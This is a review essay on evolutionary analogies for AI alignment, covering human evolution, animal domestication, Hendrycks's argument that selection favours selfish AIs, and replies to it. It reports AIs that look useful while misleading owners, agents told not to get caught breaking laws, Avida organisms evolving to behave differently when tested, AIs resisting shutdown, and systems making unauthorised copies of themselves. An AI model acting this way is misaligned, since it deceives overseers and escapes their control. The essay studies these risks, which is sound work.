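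The post also considers contraception a poor example of people departing from what evolution favoured. People have always limited their families, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Evolution gave people separate desires, including to have children and to protect them, and people still weigh these against other things. If modern life resembles foraging more than farming, as Robin Hanson has suggested, people today may be having small families for the same reasons foragers did.

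This rightly corrects the way people usually state the argument, but most of the problem remains. Hubinger and colleagues also think that selection gave people aims such as food and the avoidance of pain. And a constant criterion doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended aim. In the maze, the reward for reaching doors never changes, but training can still strengthen an attraction to red things. A developer needs training conditions in which wrong aims lead to different behaviour from the intended aim, and someone has to think of those conditions beforehand.

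### Counting humans as a success

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* answers the argument differently, saying we should judge the human case by its outcome. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities after which its good behaviour no longer holds.) Measured by gene copies, the post says, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out.

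The absence of ruins is weak evidence that species survive reaching the level of intelligence needed to build a civilisation, because no earlier species seems to have reached it. The post also acknowledges an observation selection effect, since nobody would be here to discuss such failures if they were too common.

Commenters on the post object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10 percent more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads. When the gene is rare, non-carriers leave 1 surviving offspring each and carriers leave 1.1. When it is nearly universal, non-carriers leave 0.7 and carriers leave 0.77. Carriers always do better, so the gene takes over, and the population then shrinks by 23 percent per generation.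 By the relative measure, people who could raise more children and choose not to are failing, however many humans there are.

The author replied that the argument needs only a measure on which humans are not a failure. Another commenter pointed out that selection is still operating, since groups that have more children will make up a larger share of later generations. Both points are reasonable, but neither would reassure an AI designer whose agents could do serious harm in the first generation, because selection takes many generations to make a correction.

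A still broader view is that natural selection favours whatever lasts. By that measure, a species that settled other planets would be an enormous success even if its members had few children. So far, leaving more DNA and lasting a long time have mostly gone together, so we can't learn from the history of life which one to count. But if people moved their minds into computers and stopped reproducing biologically, humanity would fail at leaving DNA while perhaps succeeding greatly at lasting.

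Whether humans have departed from natural selection therefore depends partly on which measure we choose, and nothing in nature settles that choice. A designer, however, has to judge the result by the goal set beforehand. A designer who wanted a helpful assistant and got an agent that copied itself across the world's computers would have failed, however many copies it made.

### When departing from the rule is an improvement

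Ecoffet and colleagues ask how evolution would look if someone had set it up to produce a beneficial general intelligence, and they find the human case partly encouraging. Selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, and reason spread because it helped with both. But people can also use reason to question their desires and to build institutions for other purposes. A society devoted entirely to maximising births would have little use for art, justice or deep intellectual work. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what selection rewarded.

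A designer who uses survival as a rough substitute for a richer goal might therefore want the resulting agents to outgrow the substitute. Most work on AI safety tries to prevent agents from departing from their original goals in this way. The usual worry is that a highly intelligent agent could keep pursuing a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, even though it understood that the goal was trivial. Ecoffet and colleagues say this possibility has fairly strong philosophical support, although humans seem able to go beyond their inborn desires to some degree.

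Whether an evolved intelligence would come to share our values may depend on whether there are objective moral truths, which philosophers still debate. If there are, it might reason its way to the same values as ours. If there aren't, the human case is much less encouraging, because people judge where humanity ended up by the values they ended up with. An artificial agent that departed from the rule it was selected by might be just as pleased with a result that people found worthless.

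### Breeding for tameness

Selection by a breeder can change animals' dispositions quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms. His team tested how each fox reacted to people and bred only from the tamest. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the foxes were tame after 30 generations. Many wagged their tails and sought human attention, and some had floppy ears or patchy coats.

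Later researchers traced the founding foxes to farms in eastern Canada, where people had already been breeding foxes for decades, so the experiment didn't start with wild animals. This makes it a poor guide to how fast a wild species can become tame, and it weakens the claim that selection for tameness alone produced the unusual ears and coats. The evidence that selection changed behaviour is stronger, because the team also kept foxes not selected for tameness and foxes bred for aggression.

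Domestication has also left older aims in place. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) points out that even after thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and disobey, and sheep and pigs fight for their lives at slaughter. An artificial agent needn't begin with a wolf's instincts, but a breeder might face a similar problem if the agent came from a world like Tierra, where organisms had competed to survive before anyone tried to tame them.

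Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, says domestication can leave them less able to thrive there, but some thrive anyway, so tameness doesn't guarantee that a population will stay under human control.

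### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will push AI toward selfishness even if nobody wants it to. He argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the old ones they are based on, and companies copy some designs more than others. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't need to know that this will help him leave more offspring.

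One of his examples concerns agents that run parts of a business. A careful company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less careful one tells them not to get caught. The less careful company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them. Suppose these agents start as 1 percent of those in use and companies copy them 5 percent more often than the others in each round. Their ratio to the rest then grows by 5 percent per round, and they make up half of the total after about 94 rounds, which is less than two years if a round takes a week.

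Suppose that customers and regulators also remove 10 percent of the lawbreaking agents in each round. The growth factor becomes 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the lawbreakers gradually disappear. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on whether people can identify the agents they don't want and are willing to stop using them. He expects competition to weaken both the ability and the willingness, because companies that keep checking their agents will be slower than those that don't.

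### Blind and guided selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and most breeders select against aggression. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because the conditions can hold under either. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction greatly affects which traits spread. They think he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that is true only of blind selection.

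They describe other ways AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, whereas companies borrow ideas from many competitors at once. Engineers can replace a whole design instead of altering it slightly, and they have some idea of what a change will do. But guided selection doesn't have to produce gentle systems. A military that bred AI systems to kill would have domesticated them in this sense, as long as it controlled their reproduction.

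Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry about competition by arguing that a market selects for what buyers want. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and partly because of regulation. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker where buyers can't see the fault. An air crash is obvious, but an agent that misleads its owner may look like a very good one. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that today's AI systems are opaque and have a much wider range of uses than aircraft, but reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes. They also mention that potato breeders sometimes accidentally produced poisonous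 varieties, so a breeder who doesn't understand the mechanism can get a dangerous result without selecting for it.

They also consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that an agent would already need to be selfish to have a reason to hide it, so the argument risks being circular. For selection to be the cause, deception would also have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

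Ofria's experiment in Avida weakens this objection. His organisms had no intentions, and a human controlled which of them survived, yet they evolved to stop reproducing whenever he tested them, which worked like deception. Ofria eventually fixed the problem, which supports Boudry and Friederich's point about designers responding. But he was measuring reproduction rates in tiny programs, and measuring whether a capable agent is honest would be much harder.

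Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if very intelligent AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources, selection could well make them aggressive and unwilling to be switched off. Boudry says Hendrycks's paper made him take such scenarios more seriously. Friederich became less worried about evolution producing selfish AI but remains worried about other dangers.

### How close AI is to evolving by itself

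In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the surroundings. In Quillette, Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls the paper important but disputes how near the danger is. In a letter to the journal that published the paper, Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but says the paper overstates how close it is.

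*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare failures. For example, if an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. At a million uses a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily.

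Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They say this is not yet a result of evolution, but that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, however. If every copy is identical, the system can spread like a computer virus without selection changing its aims.

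Regulators would need to know when a system had crossed from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction useful but hard to apply without measurable limits. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since an unchanging model could still be part of an evolving process, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models evolution under divided control, in which people decide which systems get computing resources and the systems determine what their successors are like. People may then be choosing only among successors that the previous system had reason to make, whereas a dog breeder chooses among puppies that differ mostly by accident.

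Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would return even if AI systems gained full control of their own reproduction, because a very intelligent system would probably plan its successors. Planning would avoid the wasteful competition that produces selfishness in nature, but it wouldn't make the successors safe for people. They would reflect the aims of the system that designed them, including any it acquired because they happened to work during its own training.
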